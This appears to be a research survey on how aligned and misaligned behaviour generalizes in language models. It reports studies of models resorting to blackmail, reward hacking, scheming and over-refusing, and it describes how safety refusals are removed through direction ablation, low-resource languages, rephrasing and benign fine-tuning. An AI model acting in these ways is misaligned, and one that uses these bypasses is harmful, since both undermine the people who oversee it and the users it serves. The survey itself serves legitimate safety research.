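Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that didn't demonstrate how an assistant should answer. Claude wrote most of it to resemble ordinary pre-training material, including blog posts and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave well, and many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and contained no blackmail. In one experiment that started from a model without chat training, a large mixture of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. All the models in the comparison then received the same generic chat training, so the mixture must account for the difference.

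The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less. But the amount of document training also varied between these models, so better recall may not have caused the better behavior. The models also answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn facts about a good character without fully adopting it.

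Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage, and their alignment continued to improve. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it trained the models toward the same behavior as the documents did.

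An OpenAI experiment removed that help, and most of the benefit disappeared. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports the experiment, which used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

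On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved ones scored about the same. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the second of these did better than the first. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behavior more efficiently.

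Later training is a plausible explanation for why Anthropic and OpenAI got such different results. Documents may give a model a weak tendency that safety training can build on but that long training on unrelated problems overwhelms. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens per copy and Anthropic's large collection had more than 300 million. The presence of reasons doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI had rejected the alternative. The choice of test matters too. Blackmail was one of only two chat tests on which OpenAI's good and bad documents had clearly different effects, and the good documents did help there. Anthropic relied heavily on blackmail to measure the effect of its documents, so its results may overstate how far that effect reaches.

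### Rewarding good behavior in one subject

The closest counterpart to the emergent misalignment experiments is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined 15 traits they wanted a model to have. Most concern honesty, caution and the treatment of other people, such as admitting uncertainty, accepting correction or shutdown, avoiding irreversible harm and protecting the weaker party in a dispute. Some are more practical, such as fitting useful advice into a short answer. The researchers used a language model to write difficult conversations in 12 subjects, each with criteria for a good response, and replaced 5% of the data in ordinary reinforcement learning with these conversations. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

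The model with trait training scored higher on 44 of 53 tests developed independently in other work, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, it did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. Its average gain was smaller on the 16 tests built from real user data, at 3.6 points, though it scored higher on 14 of them.

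These 12 subjects are broad enough that some of the tests might resemble the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model whose trait conversations were all about health, and tested it on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests and became significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A smaller gain on a test based on Betley's questions, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance. A method that confined the training's effect to health would have prevented these improvements. Another model, whose trait conversations excluded health and science, still improved on health tests.

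Another control resembles the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The good behavior therefore spread because of what the training rewarded, and exposure to difficult conversations alone was not enough.

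Some of the behavior that spread was refusal. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 7% to 40% on a test of emotional dependence. In everyday conversations they nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%. That rate is still low, but at least some of those refusals are probably over-refusals.

The researchers compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered, to separate better answers from more refusals. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven tests of traits that the training had targeted and 0.06 on the other 13. On tests of scheming (covertly breaking rules or pursuing hidden aims) and of deception in the model's reasoning, the gains were 0.002 and −0.003. The model seems to have improved on these two behaviors, which are among the most worrying,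 mainly by refusing more often. Refusing can be the right response to a prompt that invites deception, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave in a task it had agreed to do.

### When bad training comes later

If good training moves a model away from a bad character, it might also make later harmful training less damaging. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model on bad medical advice, along with a comparison model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. On two health tests, the trait-trained model lost 0.26 points on average and the comparison model lost 0.33. On three broader tests of alignment, the losses were 0.10 and 0.36. The bad advice therefore lowered the trait-trained model's health scores almost as much as the comparison model's, but damaged its broader alignment much less. This is close to the separation that Nadaf's removal of the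 persona subspace failed to achieve. But the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits, because the comparison model had received none.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the study by Tice and colleagues whose documents OpenAI used, found no such protection from documents about good AIs. It compared four models with different pre-training data, including one that had seen extra material about aligned AI and started out much less misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice still made all four broadly misaligned, with comparably extreme answers.

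Models that learn reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can become broadly misaligned. Telling the model during that training that the hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents the broader misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could convey the same message in advance, which would protect a model even from unmodified later training. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then on tasks where the models could cheat.

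The models learned to describe reward hacking favorably and approved more of their own hacks, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to hack. Inoculation prompting prevented this in the same setting. Jose and Stastny found that documents can steer later generalization predictably when they create a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. This could help explain why Anthropic's documents worked better, since a constitution for a particular AI is mostly new information. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it.

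The negative result may depend on the details of the method. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a forum post, proposes a similar approach. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on follow-ups to *Alignment Pretraining* reported modestly positive results from training that explains misbehavior away in advance, but did not consider the method ready for production. Another commenter objected that an AI that is good but cheats might be more likely to become a schemer than one trained to resist cheating and report it. The positive results are not yet public, so the experiment by Jose and Stastny is the stronger evidence for now. It also shows that what a model says about a behavior does not reliably predict how training on that behavior will generalize.

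### The same structure, or only the same pattern?

Good and bad behavior can both spread from one subject to many, and in both cases the spread depends on what the data convey about how the assistant should act. The same persona features may be responsible for both, but Kutasov and colleagues, Jagadeesh and colleagues, and OpenAI's midtraining experiment don't establish this because they measured only behavior. None of these studies compared a model's activations before and after good training, or removed a direction to see whether the improvement went away.

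The internal evidence, such as the recurring attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, comes almost entirely from models that learned to behave badly. The closest evidence on good behavior is that Dupré la Tour repaired misaligned models by restoring features of the usual assistant character. This shows that those features can support good behavior in a misaligned model, but not that training an aligned model on good advice strengthens them or works through them.

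Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for indirect signs of a common cause. They compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests, reasoning that if one underlying tendency drives many behaviors, a model that does well on one test should do well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. A single factor explained 28% of the variation, where chance would give between 15% and 21%. After they removed the part that general ability could explain, the average correlation fell to 0.063. The tests have something in common, but most of the variation between models is specific to particular tests or groups of tests. Because the models all come from one company, shared training methods could also have produced correlated scores without any single internal mechanism.

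Good behavior could also spread without any change of character. A model rewarded for checking its medical claims might learn a general habit of checking, which would make it more honest in programming too. The model trained on traits in all 12 subjects also scored 4.7 points higher than the comparison model on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. This favors the explanation, because more careful work would make a model better at chemistry, while a kinder character would not obviously do so. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests and training may share such underlying features, and regard this as part of their hypothesis.

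To distinguish these explanations, researchers could find the persona directions in a model, train it on good behavior in health alone, and block those directions in its activations throughout, as Nadaf did with harmful training. If good and harmful behavior spread through the same structure, the improvement outside health should disappear. If the improvement remains, good behavior must spread in another way, such as through a general habit of checking. Researchers would also have to measure general ability, because blocking the directions could damage the model in ways that look like a loss of good behavior.

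Internal changes alone would be weaker evidence. Rao and colleagues alternated risky and safe training and found that the internal signs earlier work had linked to misalignment, including abrupt shifts in the LoRA adapter's representations, did not consistently follow the model's behavior. A similar shift during good training would therefore not show that good and bad behavior spread in the same way.

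## How far does refusal reach, and where does it fail on nearby cases?

Refusal is the best-measured safety behavior, partly because a judge only has to decide whether a response answers the request. A model can fail by answering a harmful request that comes in an unfamiliar form or by refusing a harmless one. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes a model that would not explain how to blow up a balloon. If both errors depend on the same part of the model, as in the three-parameter example, a change that reduces one will tend to increase the other.

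### A direction that works in many languages

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They found it by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction is specific to English. The researchers translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and removed the English direction while models answered them. Refusal rates fell sharply in the other languages too. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. The models seem to use much the same representation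 of refusal in all these languages, which would help explain how safety training that is mostly in English can also work in Polish or Arabic.

The protection varies by language, however. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and under 4% in German, French and Russian, but 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. The model can refuse in the languages where it often fails, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

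Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few language technology resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these rates to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal is a matter of degree. Similarly, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives correlational evidence that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the representation of safety that the model uses in English.

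These experiments changed activations. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They took public versions of two Llama 3.1 models that no longer refused and trained them on 2,889 English examples to prefer refusals over harmful answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the rate of harmful answers across 12 European languages from 59% to 2.5%. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as much data, reduced it slightly less, to 3.5%.

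The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, benefited more from adding other languages to the training data. Its average rate was 5.1% after English-only training, including 20% in Slovenian, and 0.5% after training on all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore call English-only training insufficient. That is fair for a developer who needs every language to be safe, but most of the improvement did reach languages that were absent from the training data. However, both models had gone through ordinary safety training before they lost their refusals, so the English examples may have restored an old multilingual behavior instead of teaching a new one. The English data also made the smaller model much more likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in the wrong language.

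### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Refusal also extends across subjects. A model that refuses to help with fraud usually refuses to help with malware. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this comes from a general representation of harm. For each of 11 categories, they computed a direction by comparing a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and 100 closely matched harmless ones. They used a mixed set of prompts to compute a general harm direction. They then subtracted the general part from each category's direction and steered three models with what was left.

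Some harm signals are specific to a category. The remainders for hate and for adult content made all three models judge many harmless instructions to be potentially harmful, which should not happen if the remainders carry only the topic. For about half of the categories, the remainder did carry almost nothing but the topic. Some remainders also caused refusals, though not always the ones that affected judgment most. In the Qwen model, the remainder for hate raised judgments of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless instructions, while the remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5 points and made it refuse 7%.

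When Park and colleagues steered with a remainder at one layer, they usually also strengthened the general harm direction at later layers, even though the two were at right angles at the layer where they intervened. This makes it harder to isolate safety behaviors by direction, because two signals that are separate at one layer can merge later in the network.

Fine-tuning can also separate recognition of harm from refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the rate of harmful answers rose by at least 10 points. Simple classifiers built on the original models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after the fine-tuning. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model seems to fail mainly at recognizing harm, whereas these fine-tuned models still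 contained the information about harm, but it led to refusal less reliably.

### Unfamiliar wording and alarming words

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that the leading models of that time often failed to refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. Refusal in newer models still depends heavily on wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B answered 1.9% of a set of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 52.6% when they were worded indirectly. For most of the requests that changed from refused to answered, graders found at least one of the answers harmful, so the model was not simply responding to a milder request.

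Developers can extend refusal by adding the missing cases to the training data, but this may increase over-refusal. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a training mix with 5% refusals fixed the failure on held-out requests. The same mix raised over-refusal on borderline harmless requests from 3% to 22%, and a mix with 30% refusals raised it to 61%. They expect that more ordinary training data would improve this trade-off.

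Single words can also cause over-refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one word with a synonym in each harmless request that a model had refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing a word that had little effect on the model's response changed them by at most 2 points. They also added unrelated, alarming words to harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. The words with the most effect differed between models, so one list could not fix the problem for all of them.

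Over-refusal affects ordinary professional work too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt attributed the request to someone in a legal role, such as a lawyer. A human might take the same information as a reason to be more helpful.

### Eleven directions and one trade-off

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety, such as when a request is too vague to answer or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction accounts for all of these refusals. They assembled 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. For each set, they computed a refusal direction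 in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The refusal directions were clearly different from each other, which suggests that refusal is not a single direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled directions for refusing vague or impossible requests.

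In the behavioral test, Joad and colleagues steered the models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy stayed close to 50%. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Some directions produced moral judgments, while others produced a terse statement of confusion or a reminder that the model is not human.

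Because both rates were near their maximum, almost any effective direction would look the same on these figures alone. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and report that refusal and over-refusal still rose together, though more gradually for the directions unrelated to safety. In at least one exception, the direction for incomplete questions barely changed how often the Qwen model refused.

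To find out why different directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders on the Gemma and Llama models. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number of specialized features were active in only one or a few. The core features mostly responded to harmful or prohibited content, while the specialized ones corresponded to subjects such as harassment or to styles such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the ten features most associated with one kind of refusal produced the same trade-off. The descriptions of the features are less certain than the overlap between kinds of refusal, because a language model wrote them and described some features differently in different datasets.

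Removing directions gave further evidence of a shared core. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals in a mixed pool of harmful prompts, while removing a single direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped 81%. This is plausibly because averaging over many categories keeps what they share and cancels much of what is specific to each. If so, adding any one category's direction would be enough to activate the shared core, but removing it would leave other routes to refusal.

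This refines the single-direction account. Models have many refusal directions, but these lead to a common mechanism, which the original direction approximated well for safety refusals. The account may fit reasoning models less well, since they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined four reasoning models and found refusal less cleanly localized than in earlier models, because the decision can form at different points in the written reasoning.

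### Correcting one task at a time

Over-refusal has its own direction, so a developer might hope to remove that direction and leave correct refusals alone. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They used cases where the model refused legitimate tasks on sensitive text, such as translating an alarming sentence or classifying its sentiment.

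Maskey and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests lay close to one direction across tasks, while the direction for over-refusals varied from task to task. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and a translation request that the model wrongly refused lay closer to other translation requests than to harmful ones. The researchers concluded that a correction for over-refusal should depend on the task, and compared such a correction with removing the global refusal direction.

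| | Before correction | Global direction removed | Task-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The task-specific correction eliminated all the over-refusals in the test, which the global method did not, and it removed fewer correct refusals. But it still removed more than half of the correct refusals, as we would expect if over-refusal and correct refusal both rely on the core that Joad and colleagues describe.

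The evidence for separate geometry is limited. The main dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so the claim that over-refusals vary by task initially rested on two tasks. A larger dataset with 12 tasks and 233 over-refusals supported the claim in Llama, where the best single direction captured 80% of the variation among harmful-refusal directions but 47% among over-refusal directions. The gap was smaller in a Qwen model (79% and 75%) and a small Gemma model (74% and 67%). The average directions for the two kinds of refusal were also much more alike in Gemma, with a similarity of 0.90. A correction that works reasonably well in Llama might therefore do more damage in the other two models.

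The shared core can explain both why refusal reaches so far and why its mistakes are hard to correct. If a harmful request in a new language or on a new subject activates the core, the model will refuse it without having seen a similar example. The model will also refuse harmless requests that activate the core. Weakening the core to prevent these mistakes also weakens protection against harmful requests, while a correction outside the core has to target each kind of mistake separately. This suggests leaving the core in place and changing which requests activate it, for example through the training data.

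### What the form of a refusal teaches

Refusal training pairs a harmful request with a refusal, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The model may learn to refuse the fraud, but it may also learn to associate refusal with creating a video or with the words "Can you help me".

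To test how far refusal reaches, researchers rewrote harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary instructions lowered this to 71%, and rewriting the requests further, so that they resembled the training data less, lowered it to 45%.

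Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training mix with 248 harmless examples based on the harmful requests. The model's refusal rate on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. Some over-refusal remained on a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful, where the rate fell only from almost 100% to 59%, compared with 17% before any refusal training. The model also became slightly less safe, with its rate of harmful answers on one safety test rising from 1.4% to 8%.

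Kim and Kim changed the responses instead of the requests. They divided each training refusal into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then took models with no earlier instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, using different versions of the refusals.

With both a refusal statement and a rationale, a Llama model answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming questions in one test set. It answered 71% with the rationale alone, and 80% with a rationale that named the specific action and its danger. Direct harmful requests succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time in all three versions. On tests designed to get around safety training, the model with rationales alone did about as well as the one with both parts. Removing the refusal statement therefore reduced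 over-refusal with little loss of safety.

Kim and Kim tested the role of individual words using five that often appear in harmful requests: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, they trained a separate model on the same 256 harmful requests. They added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses where the request contained that word, and left the rest with only a rationale. They then gave each model 50 harmless questions for each of the five words.

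| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statements tied to this word | Answered, statements tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Each model refused more harmless questions that contained its own word, but every model except the one for "money" still answered most of them. Every version answered fewer questions about money, so most of that drop was not due to the choice of word. With only 50 questions per word, the 6-point change for "kill" amounts to three questions. The results for "shoot", "steal" and "drug" are clearer, because statements tied to other words did not reduce the number of questions answered.

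A refusal statement is nearly the same in every training example and comes at the start of the response. To predict it, the model only has to detect that the request belongs to the refused group, and a word like "shoot" is often enough. A rationale about counterfeiting differs from one about weapons, so to predict it the model has to represent what the user is asking for. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they removed isolated risky words from a prompt. This changed the prediction of the first word more in the model trained with refusal statements than in the model trained on rationales.

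Repeated wording seems to have an effect apart from its meaning. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered 44% of the alarming but harmless questions, hardly more than with a refusal statement. With 15 differently worded refusal statements, it answered 55%. Even a polite phrase can become a marker for refused questions if it always appears in the responses to them. Anthropic similarly found that examples with ethical reasons generalized better than examples that only demonstrated the right action. In both cases, responses that depended on the details of the situation led to better generalization than uniform ones.

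Neither Xue and colleagues nor Kim and Kim measured whether their training left the shared core unchanged, so it remains an inference that they mainly changed what activates it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) finds that training a model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise refuse may also make it answer harmful ones. In one such model, the refusal rate on ordinary instructions hardly changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the loss of safety. A filter for harmful content in the training data could miss it too, because the examples themselves can be harmless.

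## Does safety have its own place inside an ordinary model?

The shared core of refusal appears in activations, but a developer who wants to protect refusal during later fine-tuning, or change it permanently, has to work on the weights. If safety depended on a small group of weights that did nothing else, the developer could freeze or repair that group and leave the rest of the model alone. Two studies of ordinarily trained models seem to disagree about whether such a group exists.

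### A small region that safety needs

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for safety but not for general ability in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful instructions and to following ordinary ones, then selected the weights that mattered mainly for refusal.

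This safety-critical region made up about 3% of the weights. With it disabled, the models answered over 90% of harmful instructions, up from zero. The smaller model's average score on six reading and reasoning tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Wei and colleagues also broke each weight matrix into simple components, or ranks, each of which writes to a single direction. About 2.5% of these ranks were critical to safety.

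The region was small partly because they excluded weights that other tasks also need. When they disabled the top-ranked safety weights without this exclusion, the model lost its safety, but its test score also fell to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. Many of the weights that matter most for safety therefore matter for other tasks too. For example, a model that refuses to list the steps of a fraud has to recognize that the request asks for steps and that fraud is illegal. The 3% is the part of safety that can be separated from general ability, and safety also depends on weights outside it.

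Wei and colleagues also tested whether the parts of a model that represent harm are the ones that produce refusal. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, and for more than half of the heads, the classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But disabling the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced safety less, for the same loss of ability, than disabling the region they had found. Many components seem to carry information about harm, but fewer seem to turn it into a refusal.

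### The projection test

Several proposed defenses assume that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, changes the weights along directions specific to safety. If so, a developer could use those directions to remove only the harmful part of each later update. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

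For each weight matrix, let W₀ be its values before alignment training and W_A its values afterwards. The change is

Δ_A = W_A − W₀.

A singular value decomposition splits this change into components ordered by size, each with its own direction. If the columns of U_k are the k directions of largest change, the matrix

P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

projects an update onto those directions. Multiplying by I − P_k, where I is the identity matrix, keeps everything else.

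The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on a new task, which changed the matrix by a further Δ_T. They built one model that kept only the part of this update inside the alignment directions, and another that kept only the part outside them:

W_parallel = W_A + P_k Δ_T

W_orthogonal = W_A + (I − P_k) Δ_T.

Suppose k is 1, the top direction is (1, 0), and one column of the new update is (0.3, 0.4). W_parallel then receives (0.3, 0), and W_orthogonal receives (0, 0.4). If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the parallel model would learn harmful behavior from harmful training but little skill from useful training. The orthogonal model would learn the skill but not the harmful behavior.

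Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They first measured how much of each update lay in the alignment directions, using the ratio ‖P_k Δ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖². The ratio was about the same for both kinds of training, and no higher than for random directions by any clear margin, so the updates from harmful training were not concentrated in the alignment directions.

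The alignment directions did affect behavior more than random ones. The table gives results for two of the models when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The harm score is an automated judge's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Llama 3.2 1B, math accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B, harm score | Llama 2 7B, math accuracy | Llama 2 7B, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.13 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
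| With the update in random directions | 0.16–0.17 | 3.05–3.11 | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| With the update in the top alignment directions | 0.21 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 2.34 |
| With the full update | 0.36 | 4.07 | 0.30 | 3.41 |

In the smaller model, the alignment directions strengthened useful and harmful training to a similar degree. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do. The results for Llama 2 7B fit this less well. The alignment directions accounted for 36% of the full rise in harm, compared with 10% for random directions, but the gap was smaller for the gain in mathematics, at 40% compared with 30%. Wei and colleagues found their small region in the same model family, so safety may be more separable in Llama 2 than in the other models.

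To test filtering as a defense, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update in the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell only when mathematical accuracy fell too. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but it reduced accuracy more sharply.

Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. Alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety. If both acted through a shared safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. This is weaker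 evidence than the filtering test, because the harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them overlap for reasons unrelated to safety.

The same comparison for activations gave a similar result, with two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapping less with each other than with mathematics prompts. This is consistent with the evidence for a refusal direction, because two groups of activations can vary along the same axes and still lie at opposite ends of one of them.

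### Necessary, but not separate

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Wei and colleagues examined what a model loses when a part is removed, while Ponkshe and colleagues examined which directions later training uses to change its behavior.

A model's tendency to refuse could be the product h × g, where h is a weight it also uses to understand requests and g is a weight it uses only for refusal. Setting g to zero stops the refusals and leaves understanding intact, so g is critical to safety. But even if g were locked, later training could still weaken refusal by changing h. Locking h as well would protect refusal, but it would also block useful learning.

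Wei and colleagues found that freezing weights fails in practice. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 ordinary instructions made it answer 94% of harmful requests. When they froze the 67% of weights most important to safety, the model still answered 89%. Freezing helped only when training was very brief. After 10 examples, it reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safety mechanism.

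Some disagreement remains over whether safety has its own directions in a model. Ponkshe and colleagues describe their results as evidence against any linear subspace specific to safety, but the subspaces they filtered came from complete training updates, which mix safety with other things the model learned. The ranks that Wei and colleagues isolated are also directions, and removing them affected safety much more than general ability once the part useful for general ability had been subtracted. However, they measured general ability with only six tests of reading and reasoning, so those ranks may also do other things. The evidence supports the view that a small part of the model is necessary for safety, at least in Llama 2, but it does not show that a filter can protect safety without limiting what else the model can learn.

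### Training refusal through one circuit

A developer might be able to isolate safety well enough by finding the components most involved in refusal and letting training change only those, even if those components also serve other purposes. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used this approach to make models refuse one category of request at a time. The five categories were crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content.

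Kasliwal and colleagues first looked for a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behavior. They ran the model on each harmful prompt twice, once with a refusal attached, such as "I must politely decline", and once with an agreeable opening. They then used an attribution method to estimate how much each component contributed to the difference in the model's next-word predictions. The candidate components were the output channels of the MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each position in the text separately. The researchers kept the top 15% or 20% of these channels, which contain less than 5% of the model's parameters.

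They then trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to begin with a refusal and the other to begin by agreeing. Before every update, they set the gradient to zero for all parameters outside the circuit. This resembles gradient routing, but applied to a finished model. Finally, they subtracted one copy's weights from the other's and added the difference to the original model:

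θ_new = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋).

Here θ₀ is the original model, θ₊ is the refusing copy, θ₋ is the agreeing copy, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changes common to both copies, such as a tendency to begin with a stock phrase, cancel in the subtraction. The edited model needs no steering while it runs.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models on each of the five categories, which gave 30 settings. The original models refused 1% to 65% of the requests in the target category, and the edited models refused 14% to 93%. The edited models also refused 0.6% to 15.8% of harmless requests, compared with 22% to 68% under ordinary activation steering, which applies to every request.

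Two controls tested whether the circuit itself mattered. One edited the same layers without the mask, and the other used a mask that selected the lowest-ranked components instead of the highest-ranked. The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with target requests before the slash and harmless requests after it.

| Category | Original model | Same layers, no mask | Lowest-ranked components | Circuit |
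|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42% / 1.2% | 86% / 15.4% | 65% / 1.2% | 84% / 2.6% |
| Hate | 62% / 1.4% | 80% / 0.8% | 75% / 1.0% | 84% / 1.0% |
| Health | 12% / 1.2% | 49% / 13.8% | 19% / 0.8% | 51% / 10.8% |
| Legal | 4% / 1.2% | 47% / 7.6% | 19% / 1.6% | 43% / 6.2% |
| Sexual | 8% / 1.2% | 64% / 3.8% | 46% / 1.8% | 64% / 7.2% |

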